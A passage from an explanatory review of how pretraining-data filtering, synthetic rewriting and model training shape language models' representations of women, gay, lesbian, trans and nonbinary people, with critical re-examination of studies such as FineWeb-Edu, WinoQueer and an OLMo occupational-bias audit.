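In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose websites such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, sorted the sites into 50 topics using the words on that page, and applied ten filters to another page from each site. Six filters measured quality and four checked that the text was in English.

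The Gopher rules removed 47% of the pages in a topic whose most typical words were "fashion" and "women", more than in any other topic, compared with 19% of the pages about law. Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered topics like this one and found lists of product names and pages that had probably consisted mostly of pictures. Among people who described their work, the rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. The researchers chose not to study gender, because few "about" pages state it and guessing would lead to errors. Their results show that a rule about layout can remove many of the pages on a subject that has a lot to do with women, but not that the rules discriminate against women's writing.

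More recent filters use a language model to rate pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Llama 3 scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren. A smaller model, trained on those scores, then rated all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens.

A page must introduce concepts from the school curriculum to reach a score of 3. Ruth's post would score 0 or 1, as would any other couple's wedding post, while an article on the legal history of same-sex marriage could easily score 3 or more. After filtering, heterosexual couples would still appear in novels, biographies and history lessons, but lesbian couples appear in these much less often. A filter that treats all wedding posts alike could therefore still leave a corpus in which same-sex marriage appears mainly as a legal issue.

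*The FineWeb Datasets* also includes a small analysis of gender in about 10 billion tokens sampled from each corpus. "Man" was much more common than "woman" or "non-binary". The paper identifies words that were unusually characteristic of documents containing each term. For "man", these included "god" and "police" in FineWeb, and "god", "war" and "king" in FineWeb-Edu. For "woman", they included "love", "dating" and "family" in FineWeb, and "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children" in FineWeb-Edu.

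The educational filter replaced one set of conventional gender associations with another. Women appeared less in connection with dating and more as mothers and patients, while men appeared as kings and soldiers. The dataset makers reasonably consider this unsurprising in lessons on history and health, but a model learns the associations either way. The differences are slight, and the analysis misses anyone a text mentions without using one of the three terms.

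In FineWeb, "non-binary" was associated with words such as "gender", "trans" and "queer". A model trained on it would learn more about what the word means than about the daily lives of nonbinary people.

The same work offers a rough check on whether the educational filter removes misogyny in particular. It compares small models trained on each corpus by their perplexity on other text, which is lower the better a model predicts that text. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had 27% higher perplexity on Red Pill Talk, a manosphere forum, than one trained on FineWeb. But it also had 25% higher perplexity on ordinary Reddit posts, and only 14% higher on a forum for incels (men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate). On tweets in African American English, its perplexity was more than twice as high. The filter seems to have removed casual writing of all kinds, and no more from misogynist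 forums than from other sources.

### When women lose more mentions, and when men do

Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark is the most direct comparison of how filters affect text about women and men. They took five samples of about 100,000 web pages from August 2024, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. "Post-colonial" people are those from formerly colonised countries, plus minorities such as African Americans. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts and removal rates.

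| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's blocklist | −4.2% | −2.3% | −3.0% | −1.6% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase list | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.9% | −0.6% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | −0.13% | −0.11% | −0.11% | −0.11% | 21.5% |
| Profanity-check | −0.89% | −0.21% | −0.52% | −0.22% | 21.4% |
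| Dolma's classifier | −0.9% | −0.3% | −0.7% | −0.3% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | −12.7% | −15.1% | −11.2% | −17.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | −33.1% | −44.6% | −33.4% | −42.6% | 24.7% |

The blocklists and toxicity classifiers mostly remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women. They are right about the direction, but the effect on women's share of mentions is tiny. Even C4's blocklist lowers it by only about a third of a percentage point. Pornography also accounts for part of the loss, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

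The quality filters removed a higher proportion of the mentions of men than of women. The one based on pages linked from Reddit removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women, which raised women's share by three percentage points. The benchmark doesn't explain why, but Lucy and colleagues found that some quality classifiers behave like topic filters, so men's names may be more common in topics that these classifiers rate poorly.

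These figures may understate how much text a blocklist removes in practice. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only the sentences that contained a listed word, while C4's makers dropped the entire document. The method also covers only people famous enough to be in Wikidata and doesn't record their sexual orientation, so it would not count Ruth and Ana as a loss under any of the seven filters.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a filter that keeps an image only if a model called CLIP scores its caption as a close enough match. The filter was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. Such data is used to train image models, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to text.

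### Less abuse or more ordinary mentions?

The figures used to argue against filtering also support it. Dodge and colleagues found that 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" were harmless, which means the other 78% were offensive or sexual. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages that mention lesbians, of which 400 are offensive or sexual and 600 are ordinary. If a blocklist removes 500 pages in the same proportions, it removes 390 of the offensive or sexual pages and 110 of the ordinary ones. The offensive or sexual share falls from 40% to 2%. Half as many pages now mention lesbians, but a model trained on them is much less likely to learn to associate the word with pornography.

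Someone who cares mainly about association might accept that trade-off, but someone who cares about representation might not, particularly if the 110 lost pages include most of the wedding posts. Dodge and colleagues argue against blocklists. They expect models trained on corpora filtered this way to work badly on text by and about minorities, though they did not train any models to test this.

Quality filters are a poor way to remove harmful text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the filter based on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The share of flagged sentences in the text therefore rose by about a quarter. The filter based on Wikipedia also kept flagged sentences at a slightly higher rate than other sentences.

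In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for leaving some abuse in the training data. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a constant amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. They raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in six steps, training two models at each step.

The more 4chan text the base models were trained on, the more toxic their output was, but the better they were at detecting toxicity and the easier they were to correct. Li and colleagues corrected them by steering, which means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activity toward the harmless side as the model generates text. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, but too much 4chan text made the output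 more toxic again.

Their explanation is that a model needs examples of abuse to represent it as a distinct concept. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction in the model's representations and any other concept's direction. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, steering the model away from toxicity also damages the harmless concept.

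This experiment measured toxicity in general, not gender bias. A model could stop producing insults and still call every nurse "she". The models were also tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues describe 25% as exaggerated and don't recommend it. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that removing abusive text always makes an assistant less abusive.

Outsiders can rarely tell how leading developers handle this trade-off. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones disclose less about filtering than those from a few years earlier. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on Claude and DeepSeek-V3, for example.

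### Pages rewritten by a model

Developers can also rewrite a page instead of deleting it. Arnett and colleagues propose rewriting the most offensive historical texts in a "detoxified" form and adding content warnings to milder ones. This keeps scarce old text in the corpus, but it could distort what a model learns about the past if, for example, an 1890s article against votes for women were rewritten to sound reasonable.

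Most rewriting is instead meant to produce more training text. Developers have already used most of the good text on the web, so they have models rewrite existing pages. Nemotron-CC, for example, rephrased two trillion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods. The researchers have a small model rewrite a web page as, for example, a tutorial, a table, an FAQ or a math word problem. They then train a new model from scratch on a mixture of rewritten and original text, usually half of each.

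Word problems worked best in a comparison of rewriting formats. Models trained on them averaged 15.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for models trained on the best existing web corpus. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion. FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens, is based on these results.

Rewriting could remove, change or add references to gender. Ruth's post might become a seating question that leaves out the two brides: "A couple invites 84 guests and seats 12 at each table. How many tables do they need?" A less careful model might turn the brides into "a bride and groom". Rewriting can also add gender, because a word problem about mixing concrete needs someone to mix it, and the model has to decide whether to call that person Tom or Sarah. If one small model rewrites billions of pages, its habits with names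 and pronouns could spread through the whole dataset.

These are only possibilities. Niklaus and colleagues judged each method by the trained models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills. A rewriting model could turn every same-sex couple into a bride and groom without much effect on those scores, so the results don't show whether rewriting strengthens gender norms, weakens them or leaves them unchanged. FinePhrase is public, so researchers could easily check by counting the women, men and same-sex couples in a sample of original pages and in the rewritten versions.

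### Does a model's output feed bias back into later models?

Language models learn from some machine-made text, such as the translated patents in C4 and the output of earlier models in GPT-6 Astra's training text. This alone doesn't make a bias grow with each generation of models, though people often worry that it will because later models learn from the biased text that earlier ones produce.

Suppose human writers use "she" for nurses 80% of the time. If each model reproduces that rate exactly, adding its output to the next training corpus leaves the bias unchanged.

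Now suppose that each model exaggerates, using "she" four percentage points more often than its training text does. The first model learns from human text alone and reaches 84%. If half of the next model's training text is human and half comes from the first model, the text has "she" 82% of the time and the second model reaches 86%. The third reaches 87%. In general, if *h* is the human rate, *s* the share of machine-made text, *k* the exaggeration and *x*ₙ the rate in the output of model *n*, then

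*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *s*)*h* + *s**x*ₙ + *k*

As long as *s* is below 1 and the result stays below 100%, the rate settles at *h* + *k*/(1 − *s*), which is 88% here. Feedback increases the exaggeration from four points to eight, then stops increasing it because fresh human text lowers the rate. A larger share of machine-made text would make the rate settle higher.

Training a new model on machine-written stories could weaken one gender norm and strengthen another, even within the same corpus. Most characters in the machine-written stories about workers are women, which could weaken the new model's association between men and many jobs. The stories about animals have almost no female characters, which could make the new model more likely to leave them out.

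## How do models represent sexual and gender minorities?

Sexual and gender minorities appear in much less training text than women and men in general, and filters remove some of that text. They are also missing from much of the research. Hafner and colleagues cite a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language technology, which found that over 93% treated gender as having only two categories.

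### Pronouns that models rarely see

Some nonbinary people use "they" as a singular pronoun. Others use newer pronouns, called neopronouns, such as "xe", with forms like "xem" and "xyr" in place of "him" and "his". *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports over 15 million uses of "he" in the English Wikipedia, 4.8 million of "she" and 4.9 million of "they". It found only 7,400 uses of "ze" and 4,500 of "xe", or about one "xe" for every 3,300 uses of "he".

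Even those small counts overstate how often "xe" and "ze" were used as pronouns, because "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" was mostly a Polish word. In word vectors trained on the same text, the nearest neighbours of "xe" included "gtx" and "py", so the vectors captured nothing of its use as a pronoun. The count for "they" is also misleading, because many of its uses are plural.

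It is also hard to tell prejudice from noise when a word appears so rarely. In the vectors, "transman" is near "dishonest" and "careless", while "man" is near "good" and "great". This could reflect hostile text, but a rare word can also land near others more or less by chance.

Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) found in *MISGENDERED* that masculine pronouns appear in 220 times as many C4 documents as the forms of "xe". The gap may look smaller than in Wikipedia partly because they counted documents rather than each use of a pronoun, so a biography with fifty uses of "he" counts only once.

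Rarity also affects how a model processes a word. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size, so rare words stay in pieces. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) examined the tokeniser of Pythia, a family of small open models trained on the Pile. The tokeniser splits the forms of "he" and "she" into 1.20 tokens on average, and those of neopronouns into 1.87. For example, it keeps "him" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em". Those pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so the model can learn little about grammar from them.

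To test whether splitting a pronoun into several tokens itself does harm, Ovalle and colleagues further trained two copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on Wikipedia biographies in which they had changed 10% of the pronouns to "xe" and its forms. One copy kept the original tokeniser, and the other had a new, whole token for each form. Before this training, the model used "xe" correctly in under 1% of test sentences. Afterwards, the copy with the original tokeniser did so in 14.5% and the copy with whole tokens in 37.8%. Both copies were trained on the same sentences, so the difference comes from the tokens.

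Token splitting is only part of the problem. Pythia's tokeniser already keeps "xe" whole, yet the untreated models almost never used the pronoun correctly. The best version in the experiment reached 58.4% accuracy after training on biographies in which half the pronouns were "xe" or its forms, a far higher share than in any real corpus.

### Using the pronouns a person has stated

Misgendering means referring to someone with gendered words that don't match their gender. It is easier to test for than most gender norms, because once a text states a person's pronouns, there is a right answer.

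Hossain and colleagues gave 19 models a sentence stating someone's pronouns, such as "xe/xem/xyr", and had them choose from 11 sets of pronouns to fill the gap in the next sentence. Dev and colleagues gave BERT a sentence that used a pronoun for someone with a unisex name, then had it predict the hidden pronoun in the next sentence. The table gives the share of correct answers in both studies, and the share for the largest Pythia model that Ovalle and colleagues tested without further training.

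| Test | Models | "He" and "she" | "They" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues (2021) | BERT | 86% and 79% | 52% | 0% |
| Hossain and colleagues (2023) | 19 models with up to 7 billion parameters | 76% overall | 34% | 8% |
| Ovalle and colleagues (2023) | Pythia 1.4B | 78% and 67% | – | 0.3% ("xe" only) |

BERT's score of zero exaggerates the problem. BERT fills each blank with a single token, and neither "xe" nor "ze" is in its vocabulary, so it had no real chance of getting them right. The 8% is more informative. Choosing at random among the 11 pronoun sets would give about 9%, so the models did slightly worse than chance, even though the text they were given contained the answer.

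Names seem to be part of the reason. The models were almost three times as accurate with "he" for people with masculine names as for people with feminine names. An association between names and pronouns, presumably learned from the training text, often outweighed the pronouns stated in the prompt. However, when Hossain and colleagues put 20 solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on neopronouns rose to 64.7%, so the models could often use them correctly with examples, even though they didn't by default.

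These models are now very old. In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), Tang, Ding and colleagues extended the test and ran it on five newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy was notably better for "he", "she" and "they", but still inconsistent for neopronouns. *GRUFF* (2026) uses similar tests in German, which can include a sentence about a second person, who uses the neopronoun "xier", between the mention of the first person and the blank.

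Tang and colleagues also added a reverse task, in which a model is given a sentence about Alex that uses "xe" and must classify Alex as male, female or nonbinary. They accept only "nonbinary" as correct. But Hossain and colleagues point out that nobody can infer a person's gender from their pronouns, since some nonbinary people use "she" and someone who uses "xe" may not be nonbinary. The reverse task therefore rewards models for following a gender norm, the assumption that pronouns reveal gender. A model that declined to guess would be marked wrong, although that might be the better answer.

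### Adding a gender that the text left out

People ask assistants to rewrite emails more often than to fill in missing pronouns, and the assistant may add a gender when it rewrites. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 640 short texts written by 100 English speakers. Each text is about someone identified by a name, job, title or family relationship, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. In April 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text as journalism and as comedy.

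When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she" based on stereotypes. For example, Gemini referred to a social worker whose gender was not stated as "the nice lady". If the noun suggested neither gender, the models chose "he" more often than "she".

The scoring rule inflates some of these results. It counts any "he" or "she" that the model introduces as an error, even for "Mrs. Thompson" or "my husband", though most readers would assume the same gender. This is probably why titles and family terms had the highest error rates. But Kotek and colleagues also included texts that call Mrs. Thompson "they", and GPT-4o changed "they" to "she", which contradicts the writer. The error rates for jobs are lower but harder to dispute, since "social worker" doesn't indicate gender.

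The models also turned same-sex couples into straight ones. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote that Eli set the table just as "her husband" arrived home. In another, the writer is about to marry a woman called Kelsey, and Gemini had the writer joke about becoming "an honest man". These were isolated examples, and the writer marrying Kelsey could have been a man, but they show that a model might turn Ruth and Ana's wedding into that of a bride and groom.

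Sometimes the models removed a gender instead, replacing "he" with neutral wording for a florist and a hairdresser, but they never removed a pronoun that matched the stereotype. A general preference for neutral language would have affected pronouns that matched the stereotype too. Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have reduced the errors that older tests measure, especially for jobs, without changing the underlying assumptions much. Both models are several generations old, and the study left out neopronouns because the models already handled "they" poorly.

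### An audit of how models define gender

The tests so far concern how a model refers to particular people. Hafner and colleagues asked the more basic question of what models treat as a gender. They audited 16 models from five families (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral), with between 60 million and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers measured how likely models were to complete sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is" with each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use. The sentences mentioned ten sex characteristics, five conventionally male (male, penis, prostate, testosterone and XY chromosomes) and five conventionally female (female, vagina, uterus, estrogen and XX chromosomes).

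Every model always gave its highest probability to the ending "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama and Mistral models chose the conventional one of the two for all ten characteristics, and the largest models of the other families did so for most.

Hafner and colleagues then checked whether the models treated the other five terms as descriptions of people by comparing their probabilities with those of 47 random nouns that don't refer to people, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the largest T5 model, all five terms were less probable than the median noun. In Mixtral, the larger Mistral model, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

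The researchers also started sentences with "The person who is nonbinary has", and did the same for the other gender terms. They measured the probability of 40 mental and 70 physical conditions as endings. For each condition *i* and gender term *g*, they calculated a log-probability ratio:

ln P(*i* | *g*) − ln P(*i* | "a man")

If "anxiety" has a probability of 0.006 after "nonbinary" and 0.002 after "a man", the log ratio is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are equal, the log ratio is zero.

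The five terms consistently raised the probability of mental conditions more than that of physical ones. The term "a woman" did so only in the GPT-2 and RoBERTa families. Body dysmorphia was among a term's three most strongly associated conditions eight times, and panic disorder and anorexia also appeared in the top three. Mixtral was less likely to link the five terms with parasitic worms, a difference that clearly doesn't reflect nonbinary people's actual health.

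### Checking the scores

The audit's main finding is that larger models link gender to sex more strongly, based on a rank correlation of 0.89 between a model's size and its score. The score as printed can't support this finding, because it adds the log-probabilities of the 10 conventional pairs, such as testosterone with "a man", subtracts those of the 60 other pairs, and divides the result by 7.

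A model whose probabilities don't depend on the characteristic should score zero, but it can score far higher. If it gives every ending a probability of one seventh, the ten positive terms cancel only ten of the negative ones. Each of the other 50 adds −ln(1/7), or 1.95, so the score is 50 × 1.95 / 7 = 13.9. If every ending has a probability of one in a million, the score is 99.

The published scores run from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral. Mixtral chose the conventional ending every time, which would give it a score of at least 13.9 under the printed formula. Hafner and colleagues must therefore have calculated the scores another way. Most likely, they subtracted the average for the other pairs from the average for the conventional pairs. A model that gave both kinds of ending equal probability would then score zero, and a score of 3.22 would mean that the conventional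 endings were typically about 25 times as probable as the others.

Even this version is flawed because it also rewards a model for giving common words higher probabilities. Suppose a model ignores the sex characteristic and always gives "a man" and "a woman" a probability of 1 in 100 each, and the other five endings 1 in 10,000 each. It would score 3.8, more than Mixtral, without linking gender to sex.

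Differences between model families also make the correlation harder to interpret. The small models are mostly GPT-2 and T5, from 2019, while the large ones are mostly Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024, which were trained on different and probably much more text. But in each of the five families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest. If size made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 32. Size therefore probably does raise the score, but it is still unclear what the score measures.

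The audit's headline score is a poor measure of how strongly models link gender to sex, but another of its measures is better evidence that they do. It compares the probability of the same ending in different contexts, such as "a woman" after "estrogen" and after "testosterone". The ending's frequency and length affect both probabilities alike, so their effects largely cancel out. By this measure, the models linked "a man" with male characteristics and "a woman" with female ones, and larger models did so more consistently. The other five terms showed no consistent pattern.

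The comparison with random nouns has a similar weakness. The nouns have 9 to 13 letters, about the same as the gender terms, but "courthouse" is far more common than "genderqueer". A model could correctly associate "genderqueer" with people and still assign it a lower probability than "courthouse". A fairer comparison would use other rare words that describe people, such as "ambidextrous". Researchers could instead check whether "genderqueer" is more probable after "The person is" than after "The building is".

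Word frequency is less of a problem for the results on illness, because each condition is compared with itself. But "The person who is a man has" is an odd phrase, and people seldom state that someone is a man unless it matters. Without a comparison sentence about a trait other than gender, such as "The person who is vegetarian has", it is hard to know how much of the pattern comes from gender and how much from naming any distinctive trait. The list of conditions also leaves out gender dysphoria, the current diagnosis for distress about one's gender. "Body dysmorphia" may have taken its place because the two names are similar.

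The models could have learned to associate trans people with mental illness from medical writing, news about discrimination, or both. Hafner and colleagues did not examine any training text, so their audit can't show whether either source contributed. Mistral doesn't disclose its training text, and the sources Hafner and colleagues list for the Llama models come from a 2023 paper about an earlier version.

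### A harmful norm or a true generalisation?

Hafner and colleagues argue that associating prostates with men does harm, even though most people with a prostate are men. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that language helps to create the categories of sex and gender and the link between them, rather than just attaching genders to two natural sexes. On this account, people find it harder to imagine lives they have no words for, and repetition makes familiar combinations of sex and gender seem natural. A model that keeps producing those combinations would then strengthen the norm as well as reflect it.

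They add that the norm can harm people who aren't trans. Defining womanhood by the ability to conceive excludes women who can't. Doctors also sometimes blame a patient's physical illness on mental health, and a model that associates trans people with mental illness could repeat that mistake on a large scale.

In their 2016 work on word vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the link between "woman" and "homemaker". They made sure that their method still matched "she" with "ovarian cancer" as it matched "he" with "prostate cancer", which they considered appropriate. Hafner and colleagues object that this does not allow for a man with ovaries.

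The case for keeping such links is that they help a model make accurate guesses. Suppose 99 in 100 people with a prostate are men. Given no other information about the person, a model should then rate "a man" 99 times as probable as all the alternatives together, which is a log-probability ratio of 4.6. A log ratio of zero would be inaccurate. The audit treats any score above zero as a sign of the norm, so it can't distinguish a model that exaggerates the link from one that represents it accurately.

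This defence works better for some of the ten characteristics than for others. Guessing "man" from "XY chromosomes" or "prostate" is nearly always right. But women also produce testosterone, so "The person who has testosterone is a man" is a bad guess if taken literally. It seems reasonable only because people associate the hormone with men, and that association is much closer to what Hafner and colleagues mean by a norm.

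There is also a medical argument against Bolukbasi and colleagues' choice. Anyone with a prostate is at risk of prostate cancer, and that includes many trans women. A model that links the disease to "he" might fail to mention screening to a trans woman. Linking it to the organ instead would avoid this omission and still preserve the medical fact.

The dispute matters less once a model has information about the individual. If someone with a uterus says he is a man, the model should treat him as one, whatever its default. Unlike the audit, the misgendering tests directly measure whether models do this. Butler also claims that repeated defaults narrow what readers can imagine. Testing that would require a study of people who use these models.

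### Stories about gay men and lesbians

Research on sexual orientation has mostly looked for stereotypes, since being gay doesn't change a person's pronouns. In *Queer People are People First*, Dhingra, Jayashanker and colleagues (2023) took about 200 short biographies from Wikipedia and removed the names and gendered words. They then added either a sentence identifying the subject as a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man or a lesbian woman, or no sentence at all. A GPT-3.5 model wrote two more lines.

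A classifier then scored the regard of each continuation. Compared with biographies that had no added sentence, scores were 0.31 lower for gay men and 0.27 lower for lesbians, but almost unchanged for straight people. In one example about a business figure, the model described the straight man as "a successful businessman". The gay man's continuation began with the discrimination he had faced, and the lesbian's was entirely about her work for inclusion and LGBTQ+ rights.

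The difference in subject matter is convincing, but the difference in regard is less so. The classifier gave a strongly negative score to a sentence saying that a man faced discrimination, even though this doesn't portray him unfavourably. Dhingra and colleagues also note that the word "gay" alone sometimes seemed to lower the score. They then had the model rewrite sentences without the words that lowered regard. One rewrite improved the score but made the history less accurate, because it replaced a statement that society had stigmatised and criminalised homosexuality with a vague reference to "the societal norms of the time".

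The pattern fits what is known about the training text. News stories mention that someone is gay mostly when it matters to the story, so a model may learn to predict that the rest of the text will be about it. This would explain why models write about a gay businessman's sexuality when they would write about a straight businessman's work.

### Harmful stereotypes, news and tweets

For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults online about stereotypes that had harmed them. The researchers then turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity they mention. In one pair, the first sentence claims that nobody likes transgender people because they are faking their identity, and the second makes the same claim about cisgender people (those who aren't transgender).

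The test adds up the log-probabilities of the words that the two sentences in each pair share, to see which identity makes those words more probable. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotype was more probable for the LGBTQ+ identity, so a model with no bias in either direction would score 50. The 20 models tested, all from 2022 or earlier, averaged 66.5, and every one scored above 50. Average scores were highest for stereotypes about asexual people (75.9) and lowest for sentences using the word "queer" (60.0).

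A score of 66.5 means that the models leaned towards the stereotype in about two thirds of the pairs, but it doesn't measure how strongly they did so. The models may also simply have learned which accusations are made against which groups. When a newspaper reports a slur against trans people, or an activist condemns it, the text makes the slur more predictable.

The scoring method is also weak for some sentences. One template is "I don't like [name] because they are [identity]." GPT-2 and similar models predict each word only from the words before it, so the shared words before the identity have the same probability in both versions. Under the printed formula, the result therefore depends only on how probable the full stop is after each identity.

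Felkner and colleagues next trained 16 of the models further on text about LGBTQ+ issues. They trained one version of each model on 118,894 American news articles and another on 4.3 million tweets, with about 4.1 million sentences in each collection. They later corrected an error in their evaluation code, and the table uses the corrected scores.

| Scores of 16 models | Before | After news | After tweets |
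|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Models scoring below 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The corrected version still contains a mistake for one model, OPT-350m, whose listed reductions don't match its scores. This makes the published average reductions about a point too large. The averages recalculated from the scores are 9.3 points for news and 17.0 for tweets.

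The results suggest that further training on relevant text can weaken these stereotypes, at least in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It doesn't always do so, as one model, BLOOM-560m, scored 65.1 before training on news and 73.9 after. The study also didn't compare this training with training on unrelated tweets or articles, which might have changed the scores too.

Felkner and colleagues conclude that training on text by members of a community reduces a model's bias more than training on text about them by outsiders. They had proposed this idea in a smaller study, *Towards WinoQueer* (2022). In that study, tweets reduced bias slightly more than news in the smaller of two BERT models, but slightly less in the larger one.

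However, the researchers found the tweets by searching for certain terms, not by checking who wrote them. The terms included the numbers of bills restricting trans people's rights, campaign hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights and #KillTheBill, and events such as Lesbian Visibility Day. This method would include straight supporters who used the hashtags and miss lesbians who tweeted only about other subjects. The tweets therefore differ from the news in the side they take as well as in who wrote them. They also differ in length and style. A model trained on thousands of posts defending trans people could become less likely to predict insults about them, whoever wrote the posts.

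To separate these explanations, researchers would need text in which LGBTQ+ and straight authors take the same position in the same kind of publication. News articles supporting trans rights would be a useful start, since many have named authors, some of whom are openly gay or trans.

The advantage of tweets is also smaller than the near-perfect average of 49.5 suggests, because half of the models ended up below 50, some of them well below. The largest GPT-2 model fell from 66.2 to 36.7, so it now leaned towards applying the insults to straight and cisgender people. Scores were closer to 50 with tweets than with news in ten models and further away in six. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means, and many of the statements are offensive whoever they describe.

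## Do models copy or exaggerate the gender patterns in their training text?

In the nurse example, the model's loss was lowest when its probabilities matched the training text. In theory, then, a well-trained model should copy a gender imbalance rather than enlarge it. But many studies report amplification, meaning that the imbalance is larger in a model's output than in its training text.

The answer affects what developers should do. If models copy the patterns in their training text, a corpus that mentions female and male plumbers equally often should produce a model that does the same. But if models exaggerate those patterns, even a small imbalance left in the text could become a large one in the model's output.

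### 220 occupations in Dolma and OLMo

Answering this question requires a model whose training text is public. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used OLMo 7B, a 2024 base model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of the public Dolma dataset. The model was already old when the final version of the study appeared in May 2026. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows the newer OLMo 3 through its stages of training.

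Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and split them into sentences. In the sentences that named the occupation, they counted 15 feminine words, such as "she" and "mother", and 15 masculine ones. For an occupation *o* and a gender *g*, the co-occurrence count is

*C*(*o*, *g*) = Σ *n*(*g*, *y*), summed over every text *y* that mentions *o*

where *n*(*g*, *y*) is the number of words for that gender in the text. Dividing the count for women by the count for both genders gives women's share, *p*. The stereotype score for the occupation is the distance between the two shares and an even split:

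½ ( |*p* − 0.5| + |(1 − *p*) − 0.5| )

If "plumber" has 80 male mentions and 20 female ones, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Both are 0.3 from an even split, so the score is 0.3. Scores range from 0, for an even split, to 0.5, for a job that appears with only one gender.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma. "Homemaker" leaned furthest, at 84.8%.

The researchers then had the base model, OLMo 7B, continue 23 openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They also tested two post-trained versions. OLMo 7B SFT was trained on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct was also trained on preferences between answers. The researchers gave these versions requests instead of openings, such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber", so part of any difference from the base model could come from the prompt wording. The three models generated over 3 million responses.

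To measure amplification, the researchers subtracted women's share in Dolma from women's share in the output, then averaged the differences over all occupations.

| | Dolma | OLMo 7B (base) | OLMo 7B SFT | OLMo 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stereotype score | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Average change in women's share | – | −8.5 points | +10.5 points | +27.1 points |

The base model has a higher stereotype score than Dolma, while Instruct has the same score as Dolma, 0.25. The score ignores direction, so a job with 80% men scores the same as one with 80% women. Dolma scores 0.25 mainly because it leans towards men, and Instruct does so largely because it leans towards women.

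The results for groups of occupations show this more clearly. In the next table, Dolma's shares come from its published scores, and the models' shares come from adding the published changes to Dolma's figures, so they could be a few points off.

| Women's share | Dolma | OLMo 7B (base) | OLMo 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% | 6% | 23% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
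| Doctors, nurses and similar | 41% | 28% | 78% |
| Cleaning | 52% | 55% | 81% |
| Personal care | 58% | 52% | 76% |

The figures for SFT are harder to use because they conflict. The SFT score for architecture and engineering implies that women's share rose by at least 30 points, but the published rise is 20.7 points.

In the base model, women's share fell in 21 of the 22 groups, all except cleaning. It fell even in personal care, where women were the majority in Dolma, so the model weakened the stereotype in that group. This looks more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of each job's stereotype. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of 41 occupations, also distinguishes uniform shifts from exaggeration specific to an occupation. A single average for amplification can't show which of the two occurred.

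### Counting sentences in the corpus and whole responses in the output

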